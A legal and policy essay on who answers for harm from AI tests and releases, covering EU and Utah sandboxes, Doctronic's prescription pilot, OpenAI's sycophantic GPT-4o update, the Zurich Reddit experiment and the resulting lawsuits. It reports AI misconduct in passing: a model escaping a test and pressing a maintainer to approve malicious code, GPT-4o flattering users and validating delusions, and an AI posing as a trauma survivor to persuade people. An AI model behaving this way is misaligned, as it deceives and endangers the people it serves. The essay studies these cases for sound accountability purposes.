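Suppose a break-in during a test like Irregular's costs an outsider \$2 million, and a jury finds the testing firm 70% at fault and the developer 30%. In California, each careless defendant is liable for all of a victim's economic loss. The victim can collect the full \$2 million from the developer, which can then try to recover \$1.4 million from the testing firm. If that firm can't pay, the developer bears that loss too. Under Florida's rule, which limited Tesla's share in the Autopilot case, the victim could collect only \$600,000 from the developer.

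A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, so a plaintiff generally has to show that the developer itself was at fault. Exceptions exist for especially risky work, and a plaintiff would argue that attacking computers with the safeguards off qualifies. A plaintiff suing Anthropic might not need an exception, because the company told its models that they were offline without checking whether they were. Section 1714.46 would stop both the developer and the contractor from blaming the model, but each could still blame the other.

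Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### Can a victim sue a government tester?

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for wrongs by its employees much as they could sue a private employer. The GitHub maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to approve malicious code could therefore bring a claim, but he refused the code and apparently suffered no loss that a court would compensate. If he lives abroad, he would probably have to sue in Britain, because courts give foreign governments broad immunity.

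In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over the negligence of federal employees, with large exceptions. It does not permit strict liability, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1972 when it rejected a claim for damage from a military plane's sonic boom. The Act also excludes claims over the negligence of independent contractors and over officials' choices that involve judgement about policy.

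That last exception could decide a case about an escaped model. If the tester's written rules required every test to run offline and an employee left the connection on, the exception would give the government little protection. But if the rules let staff weigh realism against risk, the government could argue that leaving the connection on was a protected choice. A public tester that writes vague safety rules may thus be harder to sue than one that writes strict rules and breaks them, which gives testers a bad incentive to keep their rules vague.

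### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims can ask a court to order disclosure of evidence. If the case is too technically complex for them to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either point if they show that it is likely.

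Hugging Face could not use the directive, because only human beings can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used for professional purposes at all. A programmer might have a claim for losing family photographs, but would not have one for losing a client's files.

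A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Supplying a product for free can count as placing it on the market, as it can under the AI Act. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in a commercial activity, if nobody had supplied it before. The table applies these definitions to several tests, which involves some guesswork because courts have not yet interpreted the definitions.

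| Test in the EU | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A developer runs an unreleased model in a sealed environment | Probably not |
| Its staff use the model in their daily work | Arguably, as a first commercial use |
| A supplier gives the clinic its software for a free trial | Probably, as a supply to the clinic |
| A company's own drivers test a self-driving prototype | Unclear |
| The same car carries paying passengers | Yes |

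The EU's Court of Justice read the old directive's equivalent condition broadly. In a 2001 case, a Danish hospital had made a fluid for flushing donated kidneys, and the fluid ruined one before the transplant. The court held that the hospital could be liable even though the fluid had never left its control. A clinic that wrote its own prescription software and tried it on patients would probably be treated similarly.

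A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time the product was placed on the market, put into service or still under the manufacturer's control. This development-risk defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company running a trial to find unknown defects cannot rely on its own ignorance or limited budget. If 30,000 simulated renewals would have revealed the fault in the clinic's software, the supplier could hardly argue that the fault was undiscoverable because it had run only 300. Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances, and Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive.

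Someone harmed by a prototype that the directive does not cover has to rely on national law, which varies. In Germany, for instance, a car's keeper is generally liable for road injuries without proof of fault, so a cyclist hit by a self-driving prototype would have a strong claim. A person harmed by an escaped software agent would usually have to prove that someone was careless.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies such as Hugging Face, which cannot claim under the product liability rules, lost the most from the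 withdrawal.

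## Who answers for harm in a test the government supervises?

A developer that tests an AI system under government supervision can usually avoid some penalties, but it still owes compensation for the harm it causes. The EU's AI Act sets out this arrangement in general terms, and Utah has a similar agreement with Doctronic for the company's prescription software. Neither requires the developer to carry insurance, so an injured person could win in court but receive no money.

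### Inside a European sandbox

The AI Act has separate rules for tests inside a regulatory sandbox and tests of high-risk systems outside one. In a sandbox, the developer and a national authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance and watches for risks. The authority can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if no other measure would reduce a serious risk enough. Afterwards it writes an exit report, which the developer can use to show compliance with the Act.

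Article 57(12), as amended in 2026 and reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, bars authorities from fining a developer for breaching the AI Act if the developer keeps to the plan and its conditions and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers fines under another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority in charge of that law actively helped to supervise the test and gave guidance on complying. The developer remains liable for "any damage inflicted on third parties as a result of the experimentation". "Third parties" presumably includes the clinic's patient as well as the cyclist.

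Protection from fines currently gives a developer in a sandbox little benefit, because authorities cannot yet impose most of the fines it covers. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 59 also lets a developer in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if anonymous data would not be enough and the system serves a substantial public interest such as health. The developer must keep the data in an isolated environment, make no decisions about the people concerned, and delete the data afterwards. The clinic's supplier might be able to use old patient records this way.

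The Omnibus gave each member state another year, until 2 August 2027, to have a sandbox running. It also let the Commission's AI Office open one for the whole EU. Article 58 leaves the common rules to the Commission, which consulted on a draft in December 2025. The number of working sandboxes depends on what one counts. Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025, while *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a pilot that only simulates a sandbox. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) names attractiveness to developers, capacity and coordination as three challenges for the scheme.

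### Outside the sandbox

A developer that wants to test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority. Under *Article 60*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer may treat the plan as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, unless national law requires explicit approval. The developer must also register the test, but only officials can see the entry unless the developer agrees to publish it. The cyclist might therefore never learn that the driver who hit him was in an AI trial.

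Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent before a test. The developer must explain the test's purpose, length and any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would make the test impossible (recital on SpringLex, 2024). In that case, the test must have no negative effect on participants, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

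This consent requirement does not cover people outside the test, because the Act defines a "subject" as someone who participates in it. The clinic would need consent from its patient but not from the cyclist.

The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The clinic could do this by cancelling a renewal before the patient collects the drug, but nobody can reverse the crash. This condition is therefore more useful for a system that ranks job applicants than for one that affects people's bodies.

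If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and reduce the danger immediately. If it cannot reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system quickly.

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority and the developer agree on a plan | The authority approves a plan, or does not reply within 30 days |
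| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, plus another six if the developer notifies the authority |
| Consent | Depends on the safeguards in the plan | Required, except in some law-enforcement tests |
| Fines for breaching the Act | None, if the developer follows the plan and the guidance in good faith | No special protection |
| Liability for damage | Full | Full |

The Omnibus extended the rules for tests outside sandboxes to AI in more kinds of product, including medical devices, a category that might include the clinic's software. The clinic would also have to follow medical device law's own rules on clinical studies.

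Each member state may now write its own framework for road tests and similar tests of cars, trains and aircraft. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems* lists the conditions that every framework must include. The list includes full liability but not reversibility. Leaving out reversibility is realistic, since the effects of a car's failure to brake cannot be undone, but it means that the Act drops this condition for some of the products most likely to injure bystanders.

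"Full liability" may also mean less than it seems. Under the Act, a test that meets all the conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service "within the meaning of this Regulation". A developer might argue that the test therefore also falls outside the Product Liability Directive. The quoted words limit the rule to the AI Act, so the argument may fail. If it succeeded, the cyclist could rely only on national law.

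### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the state's sandbox by signing a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company. Despite its title, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final contract, signed in October 2025. Its initial term was 12 months, and the office could extend it once by up to another 12. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described Doctronic's pilot on 1 December as still running under such an agreement, which suggests that the office extended it.

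The agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's founders have described these checks differently. One told Fortune that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug category, which is stricter than the agreement. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which is much weaker. The office's director can change the company's plan in writing, so later changes could explain some of these differences.

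The state promised not to enforce several rules as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement:

- It will not penalise the company for having software authorise renewals without a professional licence.
- It will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the software handled, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.
- It treats some duties of online doctors, such as taking a history, as fulfilled if the software follows the agreed steps.
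- It does not require the software to produce medical records and make them available to each patient.

The last exemption could matter in court, because an injured patient would want those records as evidence. The company has promised to log every decision, but it made that promise to the state. Federal law may still entitle the patient to a copy of the records.

Utah could not waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The FDA could later reverse that position.

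The agreement preserves the right of users and third parties to seek "any legally available remedy" from Doctronic. However, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. If a court upheld that disclaimer, a patient might have no remedy against Doctronic despite the agreement. The terms would not bind the cyclist, who never accepted them.

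Utah protected itself better by requiring Doctronic to hold the office and the state's licensing division harmless from claims arising from the pilot. This makes the company responsible for the cost of those claims, but it does not stop anyone from suing the state. The agreement also disclaims any "endorsement or approval" of the product.

The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources", but it sets no amount and does not require insurance, so the company's malpractice policy is not a condition of the pilot. California, by contrast, requires a company to prove that it can pay \$5 million before it tests a self-driving car. If Doctronic ran out of money, it could not pay an injured patient who won a judgment against it or keep its promise to cover the state's costs.

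### What the pilot has found

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses that the office thought were unlikely to hurt ordinary users. The office had no strong evidence yet of any benefit.

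Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

The 97% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the software gets credit if either doctor agrees with it. If the doctors had disagreed purely by chance, the second would have approved about 91% of the disputed renewals too, and at least one doctor would have approved

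$$1-0.09\times0.09\approx99\%$$

of all the recommendations. In fact the second doctor approved only about two-thirds of the disputed ones. They were probably weaker cases than the rest, although the sample was small.

The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. The pilot's figures are also lower than the 99.2% agreement that the company advertised. That number measured agreement on treatment in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. In the same study, the software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

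Utah's terms for Doctronic list agreement with doctors as a benchmark but set no pass mark. The state was stricter with Legion, which has a later pilot for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall below the first threshold if the state counts agreement the same way.

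Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the pilot only after its launch. The state refused a day later, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a doctor still approved every renewal. The board can only advise, while the state's AI policy office can change or cancel the pilot.

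The state's register still listed Doctronic in phase one on 5 October, according to iatroX (2026). If a renewal had hurt someone by then, the patient could have blamed the doctor who approved it, as with any prescription. The harder question of who answers for a renewal that no doctor reviewed in time has not come up yet. It may soon, because in October Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

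The office published a draft law on 24 November that would answer part of that question. According to Nonalgorithmic, no mitigation agreement could waive liability for malpractice. If a system acted before a clinician had reviewed its decision, a patient could sue anyone who controlled it as if that party were a health care provider. The patient could collect the full amount from any one of the controllers. This would help the patient if the developer were bankrupt, provided a solvent hospital also counted as a controller. The cyclist is not a patient, so he might still have to rely on ordinary negligence.

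### Britain and the SANDBOX Act

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a regulatory sandbox for financial firms in 2016. The FCA can relax some of its own rules or promise not to take enforcement action, but that promise does not limit what a firm owes its customers. When it designed the scheme, the FCA considered requiring every firm to compensate customers for all their losses and to prove in advance that it had the money. It decided instead to settle protection and compensation case by case. The stricter option would have filled the gap in Utah's agreement, but it would probably have kept out small firms.

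British regulators have since opened schemes specifically for AI. The FCA helps firms test AI on real customers, and the medicines regulator's AI Airlock helps makers of medical AI work out what evidence they need. Neither scheme excuses a firm from the ordinary law on compensation. In October 2025 the government proposed going further with an AI Growth Lab, which would relax some rules for a limited time, but it suggested keeping the rules on safety, consumer protection and workers' rights in force.

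The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would apply Utah's approach to federal regulations. A company could ask the White House's science office to have a rule waived for two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. It would have to report serious harm within 72 hours and explain how it would limit the risks. The bill is about federal rules, so an injured person could still sue for negligence under state law. But ten years is a long time for a test, and by the end the company could have millions of customers who have never used the product under the normal rules.

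### Does waiving a rule weaken a negligence claim?

Suppose a state rule forbids renewing a blood-pressure drug without checking the patient's latest blood test, and the clinic's software broke that rule in the renewal that led to the cyclist's injury. In many American states, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of accident. In others, including Utah, it is evidence of negligence. The cyclist would therefore have a strong case without much argument about what a careful clinic does.

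If the state had waived the rule for the trial, the cyclist could not use this shortcut. He would have to hire an expert to explain what a reasonable clinic would have done, and the clinic would answer that regulators had examined and accepted its plan. American courts generally treat compliance with official requirements as evidence of care, though not as proof. A jury might still be persuaded by that evidence, particularly if no other clinic has used such software and so there is no usual practice for comparison.

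The general duty of care still applies despite the waiver. A regulator's decision not to punish a clinic for ignoring blood tests does not make ignoring them reasonable. The cyclist loses an easy way of proving his case, but he can still argue that the check was little burden and the danger was obvious.

How much a waiver weakens an injured patient's claim depends on which rule the state waives. In *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 case, a chiropractor without a medical licence had allegedly paralysed a patient. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show that he had treated her carelessly. The state legislature later changed this rule for unlicensed medicine, but many courts still reason in a similar way about licences. Under that reasoning, Utah's most striking concession, letting software do a licensed professional's job, would weaken an injured patient's claim very little,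 but waiving a specific safety check would weaken it much more.

In its waiver, Utah mostly promised to "forgo any enforcement action" rather than repealing the rules. An injured patient could therefore argue that Doctronic still broke them and that the state gave up only its own penalties. Doctronic would point to another clause, which expressly permits its software to authorise renewals. No court appears to have decided between these readings.

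The EU's arrangement works the same way, since a developer that avoids a fine may still have infringed the AI Act. German law, for example, generally lets people claim damages when someone culpably breaks a law meant to protect them. A German court could decide that some of the AI Act's safety duties count as such laws, and a sandbox would not prevent that.

A supervised test can also give the injured person a new standard to hold the developer to, because the developer has to write down what it will do. If Doctronic sent a renewal for one of its first 250 patients to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval, a lawyer could show the jury the promise it had broken. Legion's pass marks would be even more useful, because a result of 96% clearly misses a mark of 98%. A written plan helps only if it is specific and the injured person can get hold of it. Utah published Doctronic's agreement, but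 in the EU an exit report becomes public only if the developer and the authority both agree, so an injured person there may have to ask a court to order disclosure.

### Is the state responsible too?

Utah's pilot needed the state's agreement to go ahead lawfully. The state also receives monthly reports and can stop the pilot at any time. If a private company had this much control over a dangerous experiment, a court might well hold it partly responsible for any resulting harm.

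Governments usually have legal protection that companies lack. Utah's immunity law generally bars claims over granting permits and similar authorisations, and over careless inspections. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is immune from damages unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU banking law did not prevent Germany from barring depositors' claims over poor supervision of their bank. A claim against an authority that approved an AI test would probably meet similar obstacles, though the result would depend on national law.

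Utah's draft law defines a system's controllers to include anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to constrain or disable the system. Read literally, this might include the state office, which can end a pilot by cancelling the agreement. The legislature is unlikely to have meant this, and immunity would probably defeat a claim against the office, but the drafters should state that the office is not a controller.

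There are good reasons not to make the state fully liable. The developer knows its product best, and it would have less reason to be careful if taxpayers shared the cost of its mistakes. Officials who feared being sued might also refuse useful trials or demand so much evidence that the trials became pointless.

These reasons are weaker when the official's own mistake caused the harm. Suppose a sandbox authority tells the clinic's supplier that checking blood tests once a year is enough. The supplier follows the advice in good faith, and the patient faints because a result from the week before went unchecked. The EU's bargain protects the supplier from a fine, but the supplier must still pay the cyclist's whole claim. It would be fairer for the state to contribute in such a case, or when officials read reports of injuries and let the trial continue.

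The state also has a reason to contribute when nobody made a mistake. Utah runs these pilots partly to gather evidence for its legislature, so the public benefits from the findings, while only a few people suffer any injuries. This is an argument for a state-funded compensation scheme, which could pay the cyclist without anyone having to show that an official was careless.

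## What are users owed when a product is released before its effects are known?

Patients in Utah's pilot know they are in an experiment, and the state has published the experiment's terms. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users usually learn about a change only after OpenAI has made it, if at all. A company that releases a product this way does not need an ethics committee's approval or users' signed consent, even if it expects to learn a lot from what happens to them.

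### Society as a laboratory

Scientists are free to fail in a laboratory because the consequences mostly stay inside it. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, argue that this excuse no longer holds when someone puts an unproven technology into general use and learns from the results, because other people then bear the risk of error. One of their examples is a serious fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which began when someone used a candle to look for leaks. A major safety study the year before had not considered candles or burning cable insulation as possible causes of a major accident. Later simulations that included candles found weaknesses in almost all American reactors.

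Krohn and Weyer call a new product an experiment only if somebody has a hypothesis, a way of observing the effects and an organised research process. A change to a chatbot easily meets this definition if the company predicts how users will react and measures their reactions. The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, uses a looser definition, under which a technology is experimental as long as people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits.

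Developers reply that they can discover some harms only through use. The best argument for this is a dilemma that van de Poel takes from David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, but by the time they are clear, people depend on it and it is hard to change. Sam Altman's advice "to ship product and learn" is one response to this dilemma. Van de Poel also thinks that society sometimes has to learn by trying things, but he sets 16 conditions for doing so, adapted from the ethics of medical research. For example, developers should first use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then expand gradually and be willing to stop.

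He would have a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and the people in it would be told about it, have some influence over it and be able to leave. He does not insist on informed consent from each person, since developers often can't identify everyone a technology might affect, one refusal could block something that benefits millions, and the information people would need may not exist yet.

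This reasoning suits self-driving cars, which can injure anyone on the road. It is less convincing for chatbot users, because the company can ask each of them directly.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

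OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The group seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI decided to launch the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

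The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, a test that counted approval would make the flattery look like an improvement.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

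OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when the ratings look good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to publish known limitations even for small updates.

The table compares the release with some of van de Poel's conditions.

| Condition | The April update |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning first | Partly met: OpenAI ran many tests, but none for sycophancy |
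| Expand gradually | Barely met: a small test, then everyone within two days |
| Be able and willing to stop | Met: OpenAI began a full reversal on the fifth day |
| Inform the people affected | Not met: OpenAI did not announce the update in advance |
| Compensate for harm that cannot be reversed | OpenAI's two posts about the update do not mention compensation |

OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems, and users did expose GPT-4o's sycophancy within days. But the company had been discussing that risk in the model for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy. The case is therefore poor evidence that developers can find such harms only through use. OpenAI also learned that it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This supports its argument better, because no question set could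 have revealed that trend.

A slower release would also have limited the damage. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. A test on 50,000 people has only a 39% chance of including anyone the update harms, and a full release would harm about 5,000. Releasing it to five million people first would harm about 50. Fifty cases might be enough for the company to notice the problem, if it looks for injuries as well as ratings.

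### Why research-ethics rules seldom apply

A university researcher would normally need an ethics committee's approval to study whether flattery makes lonely people more dependent on a chatbot, but a company can usually run the same study without it.

The main US rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, cover studies that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that uses its own money to improve its own product is outside the rules on both counts. The FDA has separate rules for clinical studies of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them, so the clinic's prescription software might be covered if the agency treated it as a device. Maryland extends the federal rules to privately funded research in the state, but a company there can still argue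 that testing a product is not research.

Facebook's 2012 experiment on its users showed how little protection they had. The company changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether other people's emotions affected theirs. Two of the three authors had links to Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the study because its researchers had worked only with the results. The journal later published an expression of concern, but acknowledged that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule. The effects on people's moods were tiny. The public learned of the experiment only because Facebook published it. Companies attract less scrutiny when they keep their results private, which gives them a bad incentive not to publish.

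Terms of service are a contract and serve a different purpose from informed consent, although companies often point out that users agreed to them. Under the Common Rule, researchers must explain a study's purpose and foreseeable risks and let participants leave without penalty. They may not ask anyone to give up the right to sue for negligence. If the study involves more than minimal risk, they must also explain whether injured participants will get treatment or compensation.

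OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 capped its liability to a user at \$100 or a year's payments, whichever was higher. The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects, bars such a clause from consent forms. The EU's consent rule for testing high-risk AI outside a regulatory sandbox is closer to the Common Rule, but it applies to tests before release and would not have covered an update to a chatbot already on sale.

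### The Zurich experiment

Ethics review can also fail when it does take place. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. They wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. In some comments the AI pretended to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In one version of the test, another model guessed each person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from previous posts so that the AI could adapt its argument. The researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

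A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand. It called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers did not tell participants, even though the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The committee's advice was not binding, so nobody stopped them. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also started tailoring arguments to individuals without going back to the committee.

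The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The Zurich team had argued that the question was important and that people who knew about the test would behave differently. Both points are reasonable, and ethics committees sometimes permit deception when the risk is small and researchers explain it afterwards. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied AI persuasion using copies of posts from the same forum, without posting replies to the people who wrote them. A committee with a veto could have made the Zurich team explain why that method was not enough. The committee did identify the main problems, but no one did this for the users in OpenAI's A/B test.

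### What the lawsuits allege

Families and state governments are now asking courts to decide what OpenAI owed its users. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

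The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that the company cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch before a Google product. They also say that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

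In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It argued that, under its terms, he needed a parent's permission to use the product and relied on it at his own risk. It also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so his parents' case concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and profit before safety and ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Later that month, a group of states demanded documents including OpenAI's policies on safety testing before a release (The Next Web, 2026).

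On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states use the same lawyers and that long passages in the suits are identical. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults about ChatGPT's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

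OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that "no system can be perfect" and that it would keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

Poor testing matters differently in each kind of claim. In a negligence case, a family can argue that a careful company would have run a test that OpenAI skipped. In a consumer protection case, a state can argue that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without enough evidence. In a strict liability case, the family has to prove that the product was defective, and even excellent testing would not excuse a defect.

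OpenAI's account of the April update could become evidence if someone shows that the update injured them. American courts usually don't let a plaintiff use a company's later repairs to prove that it was careless, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But this rule probably does not cover OpenAI's description of what its testers noticed before the launch.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and in October 2026 OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI made this argument in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Google made a similar argument in May about chatbots' changing outputs, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

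The leading ruling against this argument came on 21 May 2025 in a case about another chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued the companion service Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that software is not a product, but the court refused to dismiss the case, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. However, the app counts as a product only if the alleged defect comes from its design rather than the ideas it expresses, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025).

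The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the app was defective. Other courts do not have to follow it, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge in California let a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI go ahead alongside similar state cases, but that decision was about procedure (Daily Journal, 2026).

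The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply to sycophancy. Rewarding a model for pleasing users is a design decision, but it harms people only through the sentences the model produces. I expect plaintiffs to emphasise the training and OpenAI the sentences. The EU's new product liability rules avoid this dispute by treating software as a product, and they cover medically recognised psychological injury.

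### Did users accept the risk?

OpenAI can argue that adults who use a new technology know it is imperfect and accept the risk in return for the benefits, and many surely do. Requiring separate consent to every small update would mostly teach people to click "agree" without reading.

But to accept a risk, people have to know roughly what it is. In April 2025 OpenAI did not know that the new version was dangerously agreeable, so its users could not have known either. OpenAI can also learn much more than any user about what happens across all conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that each week 0.15% of its users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

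General warnings work better for some errors than others. Ballard Spahr (2024) reported that OpenAI, in a defamation case in Georgia, cited its terms, which warned users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable". The company won in May 2025, partly because of such warnings. Someone who has read the warning can check a doubtful fact. But the warning gives much less protection when a chatbot is persuading someone that his delusions are true, because he needs sound judgement to heed it.

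Users also need a real chance to refuse. In April 2025 they could stop using ChatGPT or perhaps choose another model, but OpenAI had not told them there was any reason to. A short notice would be enough for most updates. For a change that might affect how a chatbot responds to people in distress, OpenAI could ask for volunteers first and let everyone else keep the old version for a few weeks. With 500 million users a week, it would easily find enough volunteers.

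Courts do not always enforce signed waivers. In 1963 California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a patient at a university research hospital had given up the right to sue for negligence, because people who need treatment can't realistically bargain over such terms. A chatbot is less essential than a hospital, so OpenAI could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to ChatGPT. But if a California court decides that ChatGPT is a product, a disclaimer will not protect OpenAI from strict liability for a user's physical injury.

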